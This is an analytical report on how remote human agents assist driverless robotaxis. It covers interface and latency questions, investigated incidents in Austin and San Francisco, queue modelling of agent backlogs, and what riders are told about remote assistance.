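*Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes an interface that can require less of the remote agent. In its example, the car cannot tell whether a moving object is a falling rock or a flying plastic bag. The agent selects the object on the screen and adds the missing information. A narrow question like this is easier to answer and leaves a clearer record, but it can draw attention away from the rest of the scene. An agent concentrating on whether a bus's lamps are flashing, as in the question from Austin, may not notice a child beside the bus.

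The buttons that Nick and colleagues provided did not include "cannot tell". An agent who has to choose between "free" and "static object" in a blurred picture may guess, and the car then treats the guess as a firm judgement. A fourth button would let the agent abstain, as the classifiers described earlier do, and the car would stay put or look for another way round.

### Why the 300-millisecond limit does not carry over

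The limit of about 300 ms that Senator Markey's office cited applies to remote driving, in which a person makes many small corrections, each based on where the car appears to be. If the video is delayed, the driver responds to an error that has already changed, sees no effect at first and may then overcorrect.

Delay causes less trouble when the car does more of the steering itself. Feiler and Diermeyer cite experiments by Sebastian Gnatzig, an engineer in Munich, in which operators worked with video that was 600 ms late. They drove more steadily when they set short paths for the car to follow than when they steered it directly. Brecht and colleagues report a simulation in which delay affected this kind of guidance less than it affected direct control, although completing the course took longer with guidance.

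An agent who answers a question about a stopped car does not make continuous corrections. Bogdoll and colleagues note that SAE's definition of remote assistance does not require the human's support to be in real time. Adding 300 ms to a 28-second answer lengthens it by about 1%.

Short delays matter again if the agent has to supervise the car after answering, as in Feiler and Diermeyer's design. They estimate that sending the object list and grid over the network would add at least 45 to 59 ms, based on mobile network measurements by Neumeier and colleagues (2019). This delay affects only the supervising agent, since the car's driving software does not depend on the link. But the agent is now responsible for noticing a pedestrian in the marked area, so the acceptable delay would depend on the car's speed and how far ahead the agent can see.

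### Rare objects and small samples

Even a perfect result from a study of this size would leave much uncertainty about errors. Eighteen people judging six scenes each would give 108 answers. If every scene contained a solid object and nobody wrongly cleared one, the study would pass the earlier test of judging about 87 solid objects without a mistake, but only if the answers were independent.

The participants' judgments are not independent, because they all concern the same six scenes. If a particular concrete block looks like a bag, it will probably fool many people at once. A result of no mistakes in six scenes is compatible with as many as 39% of all such scenes being misleading. Recruiting more participants would not reduce this uncertainty, so researchers need to test many more objects, weather conditions and camera angles.

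Simulated objects are a poor substitute for real ones because it is hard to reproduce the details that distinguish a bag from a block, such as a slight movement or the way light passes through thin plastic. Participants also know that a wrong answer will not hurt anyone. One way to make the tests more realistic is to use Kerbl's (2025) open-source software package, which supports both remote driving and remote assistance and connects to a real vehicle.

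The rarity of dangerous objects is harder to reproduce. An agent who has correctly cleared 200 bags in a row has good reason to expect another bag, and may look less carefully at the next object. To get enough data on concrete blocks in a one- or two-hour session, researchers have to show blocks far more often than agents see them on the road, and participants will then be watching for them.

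## Investigated failures on public roads: wrong answers and overloaded operators

Researchers have seldom measured how often remote agents answer wrongly, so most public evidence on mistakes comes from incidents on the road. Official records describe two of these incidents in detail. In Austin, a car acted on an agent's wrong answer, and in San Francisco, cars sent more requests than the agents could answer.

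### The school bus in Austin

The main record of the Austin incident is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB recommends changes but cannot order them.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. It flashed its red lights and extended two folding stop signs on the driver's side. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way. The road has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

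The Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The stopped Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the vehicle behind it. There was no crash.

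The NTSB has not given a cause or the time between the question and the reply, and nothing published shows that delay played a part. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so no change in the bus had made a correct answer wrong.

The weather was clear and the road was dry, which rules out fog and rain. The NTSB does not mention glare, but it is possible, since the sun had risen only about half an hour earlier and an eastbound car would have faced roughly towards it.

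The agent may also have seen other drivers pass the bus, as four did before the reply. Someone watching the video might take this as a sign that the signals were off, but in Austin it would be weak evidence. The trade publication School Bus Fleet reports that the school district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations in the 2025–26 school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

The wording of the question may have contributed too. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off, and the published account does not show which the agent meant. The question also did not ask whether the car could go, but the software treated the agent's answer as clearance to proceed. Asking "Are the red lights flashing?" as a separate question would have directed the agent's attention to the lights.

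### What the power to refuse was worth

The car had correctly stopped, but the agent's reply led it to move again. The car could refuse advice, but this helped little here because it was unsure of the signals itself. Under the illustrative losses used earlier, though, a car that began at even odds should have stayed stopped even after the reply.

Other vehicles can also hide a child from a self-driving car until it is too late to stop. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings on a collision in Santa Monica, California, that January. A child got out of a queuing car and ran across the road between two vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries. The remote agent's only reported actions were to call the emergency services after the collision and later direct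 the car to the kerb.

Engineers could limit the harm from a wrong "No" by requiring more evidence to release the car than to keep it stopped. A single "Yes" would keep the car stopped, but a "No" would release it only if a second agent agreed or the car got a clear view of the lamps. The extra wait would usually be short, because a school bus drives off once the children are on board. The same rule would cause much longer delays at a concrete block, which doesn't move, and would need an exception for a broken-down bus.

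An earlier wrong clearance was reported before the one in Austin. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco ran a red light after a remote agent mistakenly told it to proceed, according to a Forbes report that March. A moped rider entering the junction fell, but the car did not hit the moped. Driverless cars can normally read a traffic light without help, so the car should have had more information to check the agent's instruction against than in Austin.

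### School bus violations with no known agent

The Austin incident followed months of similar violations, but official records suggest that the driving software caused the earlier ones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, opened an investigation in October 2025 after media coverage of an event in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of it and along its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. The document does not mention a remote agent.

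Waymo traced a group of these violations to a software release of 20 August 2025 and explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and the release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. A car that had correctly stopped for a bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

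Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The fix makes the car stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but only if the software recognises either signal. In January, the car sent a question about the signals to a person instead. The fix may therefore have worked as designed without protecting the car from a wrong answer.

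The school district counted more violations than the number of citations in the recall report. On 24 November, Topka (2025) of NHTSA emailed Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin and asked whether it had stopped driving at the times when children travel, as the district had requested (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. By the time the NTSB began its investigation, the cars had received at least two dozen citations in Austin, at least four of them after the software update. Nothing published shows how many of these cars had asked a remote agent for help.

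On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the remedy in a Waymo recall had worked. A recall query is not a finding of fault. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing. NHTSA found that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that NHTSA also intends to identify the causes of the later incidents.

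According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure. The first known event in the 2025 recall did not lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Schools also close for much of the summer. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin has enforcement cameras on its buses, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car.

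If agents' wrong answers caused several of the later incidents, better detection of flashing lights would help mainly by reducing the number of questions cars send to agents. Waymo would also have to change how it trains agents, words the questions or weighs the answers.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic signals. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Some requested agents' confirmation that they could cross at dark signals. Future Transport-News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage* reports that Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution earlier in its deployment.

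According to Waymo, its cars had no notable problems during the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual, agents took longer to reply, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. The company suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. The surge began within minutes of sunset, when an unlit signal becomes harder to see. Waymo does not link the surge to sunset in its filing, and the timing may be a coincidence.

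The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, quotes a company statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The filing also lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, totaling at least 53 hours. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the remaining cars. The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it overstates how often a car was waiting for an agent. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, no more than about 23% of the crossings would have involved a stop that long.

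The effects on the city were serious in a few cases. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. and arrived 40 minutes late. Another stopped car held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes.

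City dispatchers also had to wait. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting more than two and a half hours in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One dispatcher who was trying to clear a fire engine's route called at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, so the suspension did not clear the streets quickly.

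The two accounts disagree on how often first responders moved the cars. Waymo knew of two cases in which they had moved its cars by hand, while the city's records contain at least four incidents in which they moved driverless cars. The city acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut, but it believes its staff recorded too few incidents because they were busy with the emergency.

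### Too many requests or a poor connection

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts first suspected the power cut had disrupted the mobile network. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* quotes an early statement from a Waymo spokesperson, who attributed some of the delays to the scale of the power cut and its "impact on local connectivity". Waymo's January filing instead attributes the slow replies to the volume of requests and does not mention connectivity.

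The published figures make it hard to explain the delays by volume alone. If the 7,000 crossings were spread evenly between noon and 5:55 p.m., there would have been about 20 a minute. If each took an agent 20 seconds to answer, seven agents could have handled them all. Even if half the crossings took place in the last 55 minutes, they would have occupied about 21 agents. Two months later, Waymo said it had about 70 on duty worldwide.

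Several explanations could reconcile these numbers. The requests may have come in a shorter burst, or only some of the agents may have been certified for this type of question. Each answer may also have taken far longer than 20 seconds at a dark and crowded junction, and a poor connection would have added to that time. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing how long requests waited for an agent and how long agents then took to answer.

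Smith also speculates that the company's system for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse, or that the cars may have refused what the agents recommended. The car in Austin should have doubted the wrong answer it accepted, but a car that rejects too many correct answers would block the junction. Smith also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who answered requests in the order they arrived might have cleared a car that still had no room to move.

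Koopman, quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, called the event an apparent "operational management failure". That judgement holds under most of these explanations, because a company can foresee both a surge of requests and a network failure during a power cut.

### How a backlog grows

A pool of agents can quickly go from half idle to overwhelmed. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has 3,000 cars on the road, each car asks for help twice an hour, and each answer takes an agent 20 seconds. The cars send 100 requests a minute, which keep about 33 agents busy. If 70 agents are on duty, they can answer 210 requests a minute, so just over half of them are idle at any moment.

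If the rate triples to six requests per car per hour, the cars send 300 requests a minute. The agents still answer 210, so the backlog grows by 90 a minute.

It does not grow at that rate for long. A car that cannot move until it gets an answer makes no new requests while it waits, so the flow of requests falls as more cars stop. Let Q be the number of cars waiting or being helped. The other 3,000 − Q cars each make 0.1 requests a minute, and the backlog stops growing when they send only as many as the agents can answer:

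0.1 × (3,000 − Q) = 210, so Q = 900

The queue stabilises because nearly a third of the fleet has stopped. With 900 cars in the queue and 210 answers a minute, each car waits a little over four minutes. The table shows how this changes with how long each answer takes and the size of the fleet, always with 70 agents.

| Cars on the road | Requests per car per hour | Time per answer | Requests a minute at first | Answers a minute | Cars stopped once the queue is stable | Response time |
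|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2 | 20 s | 100 | 210 | About 33 | About 20 s |
| 3,000 | 6 | 20 s | 300 | 210 | 900 | 4.3 minutes |
| 3,000 | 6 | 40 s | 300 | 105 | 1,950 | 19 minutes |
| 1,500 | 6 | 20 s | 150 | 210 | About 50 | About 20 s |

Doubling the time per answer far more than doubles the wait, and the conditions that produce extra requests, such as dark junctions full of confused drivers, probably also make each request harder to answer. Halving the number of cars on the road removes the backlog, but a company can only do this quickly if the cars have somewhere to go. In San Francisco, the power cut also affected Waymo's facilities, and the company had already begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo later directed the fleet to pull over and park so that it could bring the cars back in waves.

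The calculation assumes that every car stays stopped until someone answers. This assumption fits the confirmation checks at dark signals, but most of Waymo's other requests resolve themselves before an agent replies, so they would add less to the queue.

Chance alone would almost never cause such an overload. If 3,000 cars made requests independently and together averaged 100 a minute, the number would rarely exceed 130 and would practically never reach 210. But a power cut darkens many signals at once, and because the cars run the same software, they tend to become unsure of the same things. Stopped cars then cause traffic jams and odd manoeuvres by other drivers, which prompt more requests. A company that plans its staffing from average demand will therefore have too few agents in these situations.

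Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that the event was "not an edge case", since California often loses power. San Francisco's records support her point that companies should have expected trouble. During an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since added internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can act earlier. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests.

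Probability explains why the regional marking makes sense. Suppose the software mistakes a working signal for a dark one once in 1,000 approaches, and one signal in 1,000 is really dark on a normal day. A signal that looks dark then has only about a 50% chance of being dark, so asking an agent is worthwhile. If half the signals in a district have lost power, the chance rises to 99.9%, and asking an agent adds little.

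This reduces the need for agents, but the marking has to be current. When power returns to a few streets at a time, a car using an outdated marking could treat a working signal as a four-way stop. The company also has to recognise the blackout before the backlog forms. In the example with 300 requests a minute, several hundred cars would already be waiting after ten minutes.

Marking a region would not help if a flood or an earthquake left the signals working but filled the roads with debris, because the cars would face many unclassified objects, each of which might need a separate answer.

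### Cars that did not ask

Remote agents can answer only the questions they receive. In Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's 2019 final report, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time, it discarded her movement history, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver on board was looking at her phone. Remote assistance played no part in the crash.

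A request would probably not have saved her. The car was about 110 metres away and travelling at roughly 44 mph when it first detected her. With the 5.4-second response time from the earlier example, a reply would have arrived 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car needed to slow down as soon as it detected something it could not classify consistently. It could have stopped from 45 mph within about 67 metres by braking at 3 m/s².

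A more recent recall concerns cars that drove into motorway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed a lane. The report does not indicate that any of them had contacted an agent about the cones.

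Remote assistance appears only in the remedy, which includes changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" if a car enters such a zone. That could help a car get out. Keeping it from entering requires either that the software recognise the closure or that the company know about it in advance, and the remedy includes measures for both.

### Counting only the failures

These incidents don't show how often agents are wrong, because investigators examine failures and nobody publishes the number of successes. The Austin case is compatible with one wrong answer in 100,000 questions about school buses, which would be an excellent record, or with one in 20, which would exceed the highest acceptable error rate of about 3.4% in the earlier worked example.

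The same gap affects comparisons with human drivers. Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that it is confident they perform better than people. It said human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year before enforcement reduced the number. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars are perhaps ten times worse than people.

If human drivers still committed 5,000 violations in the half of the school year in which Waymo's cars committed about 25, the cars would account for about 0.5% of the total. Their violation rate would be lower than the human average if they made up more than 0.5% of the vehicles that met stopped school buses, but about ten times the human average if they made up only 0.05%. Neither Waymo nor the district has published that share.

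Which failures appear in the record also depends on how they come to light. The Austin bus had several external cameras, which gave the NTSB video of the whole sequence. If an agent wrongly clears a car to drive over a hard object on an empty street, the only evidence may be in the company's logs. If an agent needlessly refuses to clear a car, an investigation is even less likely, since the car just stays stopped for longer.

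## What passengers are told, and what it does to their trust

The car that passed the school bus in Austin was empty, so no passenger could point out the bus's flashing red lights. A passenger would probably not have known that the car had sent a question to a remote assistant, or that someone in Michigan had answered it. Robotaxi companies describe remote assistance on their websites and in letters to officials, but riders learn little about it during a trip. A fuller explanation might help riders judge how reliable the car is, or it might only worry them. Few experiments help show which is more likely.

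### What riders learn from the app and the screen

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with the California Public Utilities Commission in January, describes what its riders see. People who open an account must acknowledge that the service is driverless. A safety video plays at the start of their first trip. On every trip, the in-car screen shows the arrival time and destination, as well as instructions if something interrupts the ride. It also has buttons for pulling over and calling Rider Support.

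Waymo also describes remote assistance to the regulator in this filing. Riders can read about it on Waymo's blog, but mainly if they look for it. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, a help page that covers braking, cameras and collisions, does not mention it. Riders read there that the autonomous driving system does the driving, which is correct under SAE's definitions but does not indicate that a person may help.

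An older help article comes closer to explaining a stop for an unclassified object. In it, Waymo writes that the car sometimes "just needs a moment to decide how to proceed" and may then continue on its own. This fairly describes the many requests for help that the car resolves on its own, but it leaves out the cases in which the car is waiting for a person's answer.

Waymo riders can also turn on spoken announcements, an accessibility feature. These cover important events and some manoeuvres, such as turns, and can include why the car is yielding. Waymo already has a way to explain a stop aloud, although its published examples concern ordinary traffic rather than questions to a remote agent.

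People outside the car may hear a more direct explanation. Waymo's staff can play messages through the external speakers, including "I can't move at the moment but help is on the way." They don't always do so when it would help. During a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a robotaxi stopped sideways across a road in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a video in which a woman pleads with the unresponsive car to go. A police officer scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo, then drove it away. The ambulance took another route.

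Zoox's riders may need an explanation more, because some of them can't see the road ahead. The company, which began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, seats its riders facing each other, according to *Amazon’s New Robotaxi Looks Like a Toaster and Has No Steering Wheel* (Small, 2026). Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) says the vehicle can reverse its direction of travel without turning around, so a rider may face forwards on one stretch and backwards on the next.

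Each seat has a tablet beside it, but a written message would not reach everyone. Evinced's *Zoox accessibility and the curb* describes a trip on which Lucy Greco, a blind rider, waited for spoken instructions but received none.

### Support for the rider and assistance for the car

A rider who wants to know why a Waymo has stopped can press a button and speak to Rider Support. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* similarly advises riders to tap "Support" on the touchscreen or in the app to reach a representative if the ride stops unexpectedly.

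At Waymo, the support representatives who help people and the remote agents who respond to requests from cars work on separate teams. Rider Support receives live information about the trip's status, but the filing does not specify whether this includes the car's request to the remote agent. A support representative might therefore know only that the car has stopped.

Support may also come too late to explain a short stop. Waymo typically answers riders' calls within 60 seconds, but a car that gets an answer from remote assistance in a few seconds could be moving again before the rider gets through. If a trip is interrupted for longer, Waymo checks on the riders itself and can send them another car.

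### Who can see and hear inside

Riders who learn about remote agents may wonder whether those agents are watching them. In its privacy policy, updated on 25 August, Waymo (2026) says that it records video inside the car during trips, but records sound only during voice calls with Rider Support or when riders enable the microphones. On an older page, *Cameras inside the car*, Waymo mentions only the support calls, so the option to enable the microphones appears to be newer.

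A car can record video without anyone watching it live. Remote agents use the exterior cameras to answer questions about the road, but checking whether a car is empty or clean requires looking inside.

Many riders seem unsure whether someone is watching them during a ride. Motor1's *How Do They Know?* describes customers who tried to sneak a fifth person into a Waymo and then got a call. One person who saw their video asked, "Is someone watching you while you're in the car?"

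Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* says that the cabin camera and sound detection are off by default until needed, for example when a rider requests support or there is an emergency. Neither example involves a question about the road, so riders could reasonably expect the camera to stay off while an agent looks at an obstacle, but "until needed" leaves Tesla some freedom to turn it on. The notice treats riders in the invitation-only early access programme separately.

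Some of the concern is about how companies later use the video. In April 2025 Waymo denied a media report that it planned to use interior camera data to identify people or personalise advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *Waymo Denies Plan to Use Robotaxis’ Interior Cameras to Personalize Ads*.

A message about remote assistance could add to the confusion. Passengers might take "A person is checking" to mean that someone is looking at them. "A person is looking at the road ahead" would be clearer, provided the agent sees only video from the exterior cameras.

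### What experiments have measured

Trust can mean several things in these studies. Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the car is, so measuring it requires comparing people's trust with the car's performance, including its mistakes. Comfort is how people feel during the ride, and willingness to ride is whether they would take another. A rider who knows nothing about the car's uncertainty may be comfortable and report high trust, but that trust is not calibrated.

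*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) builds on a model by Hoff and Bashir that divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, learned trust comes from experience with it, and situational trust depends on the circumstances. A message during one stop mainly affects situational trust, although repeated messages could change learned trust.

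The most relevant recent experiment, *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), tested when a car should speak to its passengers. In the study, 41 people took simulated rides in a virtual-reality passenger seat. Under one policy, the car explained each of six events as soon as it began. Under the other, it spoke at once about an emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds before mentioning a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival time, and stayed silent about the other three events. Participants watched the road during two of the events and used a phone during the other four.

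After each event, participants gave ratings from 1 to 7. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the rating for the car that always spoke immediately first, then the rating for the selective car.

| Event | What the selective car did | Interruption | Usefulness | Trust in the decision to speak or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Stayed silent | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.71, 2.39 | 5.29, 4.63 |
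| Work zone | Stayed silent | 3.90, 1.63 | 3.85, 2.51 | 5.05, 4.71 |
| Mild slowdown | Stayed silent | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.56, 2.44 | 4.29, 4.98 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Spoke after 20 seconds | 4.34, 2.51 | 5.10, 4.78 | 4.73, 5.00 |
| Later arrival time | Spoke after 20 seconds | 4.02, 2.56 | 3.98, 4.22 | 4.44, 4.88 |
| Emergency vehicle | Spoke at once | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.93 | 5.88, 5.56 |

People rated the selective car as much less interruptive, with an average of 2.14 against 3.71. The effect size was 1.07, meaning that the average difference was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the differences between participants. But they found its communication less useful, at 3.71 against 4.51, an effect size of 1.17. The events in which the car stayed silent accounted for the lower usefulness rating. Waiting 20 seconds made no significant difference to usefulness.

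The blocked drop-off point is the event most like a stop for an unclassified object, since something is in the way and the rider may not be looking. Delaying that message raised its appropriateness rating from 4.05 to 5.00. A company could probably wait several seconds before explaining a stop, and many requests would resolve themselves in that time. But a sudden stop in traffic is more alarming, so riders might want an explanation sooner.

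Average trust was almost identical, at 4.95 for the car that always spoke and 4.96 for the selective one. Communication could still affect trust, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about half a point in either direction, and the question was about the decision to speak or stay silent, not the car's driving. After each set of rides, Hamid and colleagues asked more general questions about confidence, reliability and trustworthiness. The selective car scored 5.08 and the other 4.66, which was not a significant difference either.

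The average also combines opposite reactions. Participants who already trusted automated cars tended to give the selective car higher trust ratings, while those with low initial trust tended to prefer the car that always spoke. The correlation was strong (0.72). A rider who distrusts the car may take silence as a sign that it has missed something. One participant wrote that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event".

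For the emergency vehicle, both cars gave the same message at the same moment, yet participants rated the selective car as slightly more interrupting, and the difference was statistically significant. Other parts of the ride evidently influenced the ratings, so a difference of about half a point on a single event is weak evidence.

Participants were 19 to 30 years old, and 33 of the 41 had never been in an automated vehicle. None of the scripted events was a driving mistake, so the experiment could not test whether messages help people notice when they should trust the car less.

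### Timing, uncertainty and the person at the other end

In a 2019 simulator experiment with 32 people, Na Du and colleagues found that explaining the car's actions beforehand produced higher trust than explaining them afterwards, but they found no difference in anxiety. The participants sat in the driver's seat, so the results may not fully apply to passengers. A car can rarely explain an unexpected stop in advance, but it can explain why it is about to move again.

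In a 2013 study of 59 drivers by Tove Helldin and colleagues, those who saw a display of the car's uncertainty trusted the system less but took control faster when they needed to, which suggests their trust was better calibrated. A robotaxi passenger cannot take control, so the benefit of such a display would be smaller.

Hamid and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people understood and trusted a car more when it explained why it acted than when it only described the action. This suggests that the message "stopping for an object ahead" would be more helpful than "stopping", at least to someone who cannot see the object.

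No published experiment appears to have tested whether passengers trust a car more or less when they know a remote person is available or has just intervened. There also appears to be no public survey of what robotaxi riders know about remote agents. News reports and online comments show that some people are surprised by the arrangement, but not how many.

### Four messages for one stop

The table covers a case in which the car has stopped in its lane for a pale lump it cannot classify and has asked a remote agent for help. No published study appears to have tested messages to passengers about an unclassified object, so the effects in the table are inferred from related experiments.

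| Message | Likely effect on the rider | What the rider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | No interruption, but no sign that the car has noticed the object, which matters most to people who already distrust it | Look outside, call support or end the trip |
| "Waiting for the road to clear" | More comfort and higher stated trust, for as long as the rider believes it | Wait |
| "Object ahead not recognised, a person is checking" | Better calibrated trust, perhaps with lower stated trust, and an unknown effect from mentioning a person | Look at the object, or ask support a specific question |
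| A report after the trip | No change in comfort during the stop, but more to learn from afterwards | Complain about a particular decision, or choose another service |

Telling passengers nothing is easiest to defend when the stop is short or they can see the reason for it. It would be a poor choice when a passenger is facing backwards in a Zoox, or when the car has been blocking a lane for a minute.

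The message "Waiting for the road to clear" is accurate when the car is waiting for a cyclist to pass. It is misleading when the car has stopped for a plastic bag on an otherwise empty road, because the bag may never move and the car is waiting for a remote assistant to identify it. A rider watching the road might conclude that the car has malfunctioned, while a rider looking at a phone might accept the message and trust the car because of a false explanation.

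The message "Object ahead not recognised, a person is checking" can also be inaccurate, because nobody is checking while the request waits in a queue. If a company had displayed it during the San Francisco power cut, some riders could have seen it for minutes before an agent opened their car's request. "We have asked a person to look" would be true as soon as the car sent the request.

The wording would also have to change with the question. In the Austin case, "Checking whether the school bus ahead has its lights flashing" would have been more accurate, and a passenger could have looked at the bus and noticed that the car was wrong to move off.

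Such a passenger could even help, because they see the object directly, sometimes from only a few metres away, while the remote agent sees compressed video. In the earlier worked example, an agent's report of "clear" reduced the probability of a solid object from 10% to about 0.2%. Suppose the passenger then reports that the object is concrete, and such reports are right 95% of the time for both solid and harmless objects. The probability rises to about 4%, and the expected loss from driving on is 41, compared with 5 for stopping, so the car should stay where it is.

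The company should be more cautious when a passenger says the object is only a bag, because passengers want to get going and have no training. A sensible rule would let a passenger's report keep the car stopped but not clear it to move. To use the report at all, the company would need to connect the passenger to the remote agent quickly, and an ordinary support call may take too long.

A report sent after the trip avoids the problem of timing. It could state when and where the car stopped, what question it sent the remote agent, what the agent answered and how long the answer took. It would also reach riders who missed the events during the trip, such as those who were asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the car door.

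The experiment offers only limited support for an end-of-ride report, because its delayed messages came just 20 seconds later. One participant was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely", which suggests that a later record has some value, though it would not calm anyone during the stop.

These messages can be combined. The car could stay silent for about ten seconds, give a short, accurate reason if it is still waiting, and include the request in the trip record. After a hard stop, it could give a message immediately. This would fit the available evidence better than using any one message for every stop.

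### Choice and complaints

The strongest reason to tell people that remote agents exist is that knowing may affect whether they ride. Some would be reassured, and others would object to agents working overseas or to cameras in the cabin. A sentence during sign-up would let them decide before they get in the car and would not interrupt a trip.

Telling riders when a stopped car has asked a remote agent for help could help them calibrate their trust, but only to a limited extent. Suppose agents wrongly clear a car to proceed once in 1,000 requests, and a regular rider learns of two requests a week. On average, that rider would wait nearly ten years to experience a wrong clearance. A rider who saw no errors in that time could not tell from experience whether the error rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Messages can show riders when the car is unsure, but riders would need published error rates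 to know how much to trust the agents' answers.

The benefit for complaints is more certain. Waymo records every contact with Rider Support and sorts it by subject. A rider who complains that "the car stopped for no reason" gives the company little information, and cannot tell from the reply whether software or a person made the decision. If the trip history listed each question the car sent to a remote worker, and when, the rider could ask about a particular answer. Waymo's privacy policy already lets residents of some states request a copy of their personal information, but a car's question about a plastic bag may not count as personal information.

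### Alarm, exits and false reassurance

Companies might reasonably fear that these messages would frighten people. When Waymo's use of overseas agents became widely known, The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* called some of the reactions needlessly alarmist, arguing that Waymo's software always remains in full control. This is true of steering and braking, but it did not protect the car in Austin from a wrong answer. Some of the alarm probably came from surprise, which earlier disclosure would reduce.

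A passenger who reads "object ahead not recognised" and imagines something dangerous might also be frightened enough to get out into traffic. Waymo says passengers can pause the ride and leave at any time, according to InsideEVs' *Poor Dude*, which reports on riders who believed they were trapped. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* explains how to override the door control by touching and holding an icon.

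A passenger who is told nothing after the car stops may also decide to get out and walk. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) lists sudden stops among the problems some riders have had. No published study appears to have counted how many passengers get out under different messages. Lack of control can itself be unpleasant, a complaint expressed in the title of *I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025), a large online study of trust in automated cars. A message could therefore include something the passenger can do, such as staying buckled and tapping a button to talk to someone. Waymo's cars also warn riders who open a door when a cyclist or another road user is approaching, which reduces the danger if they do leave.

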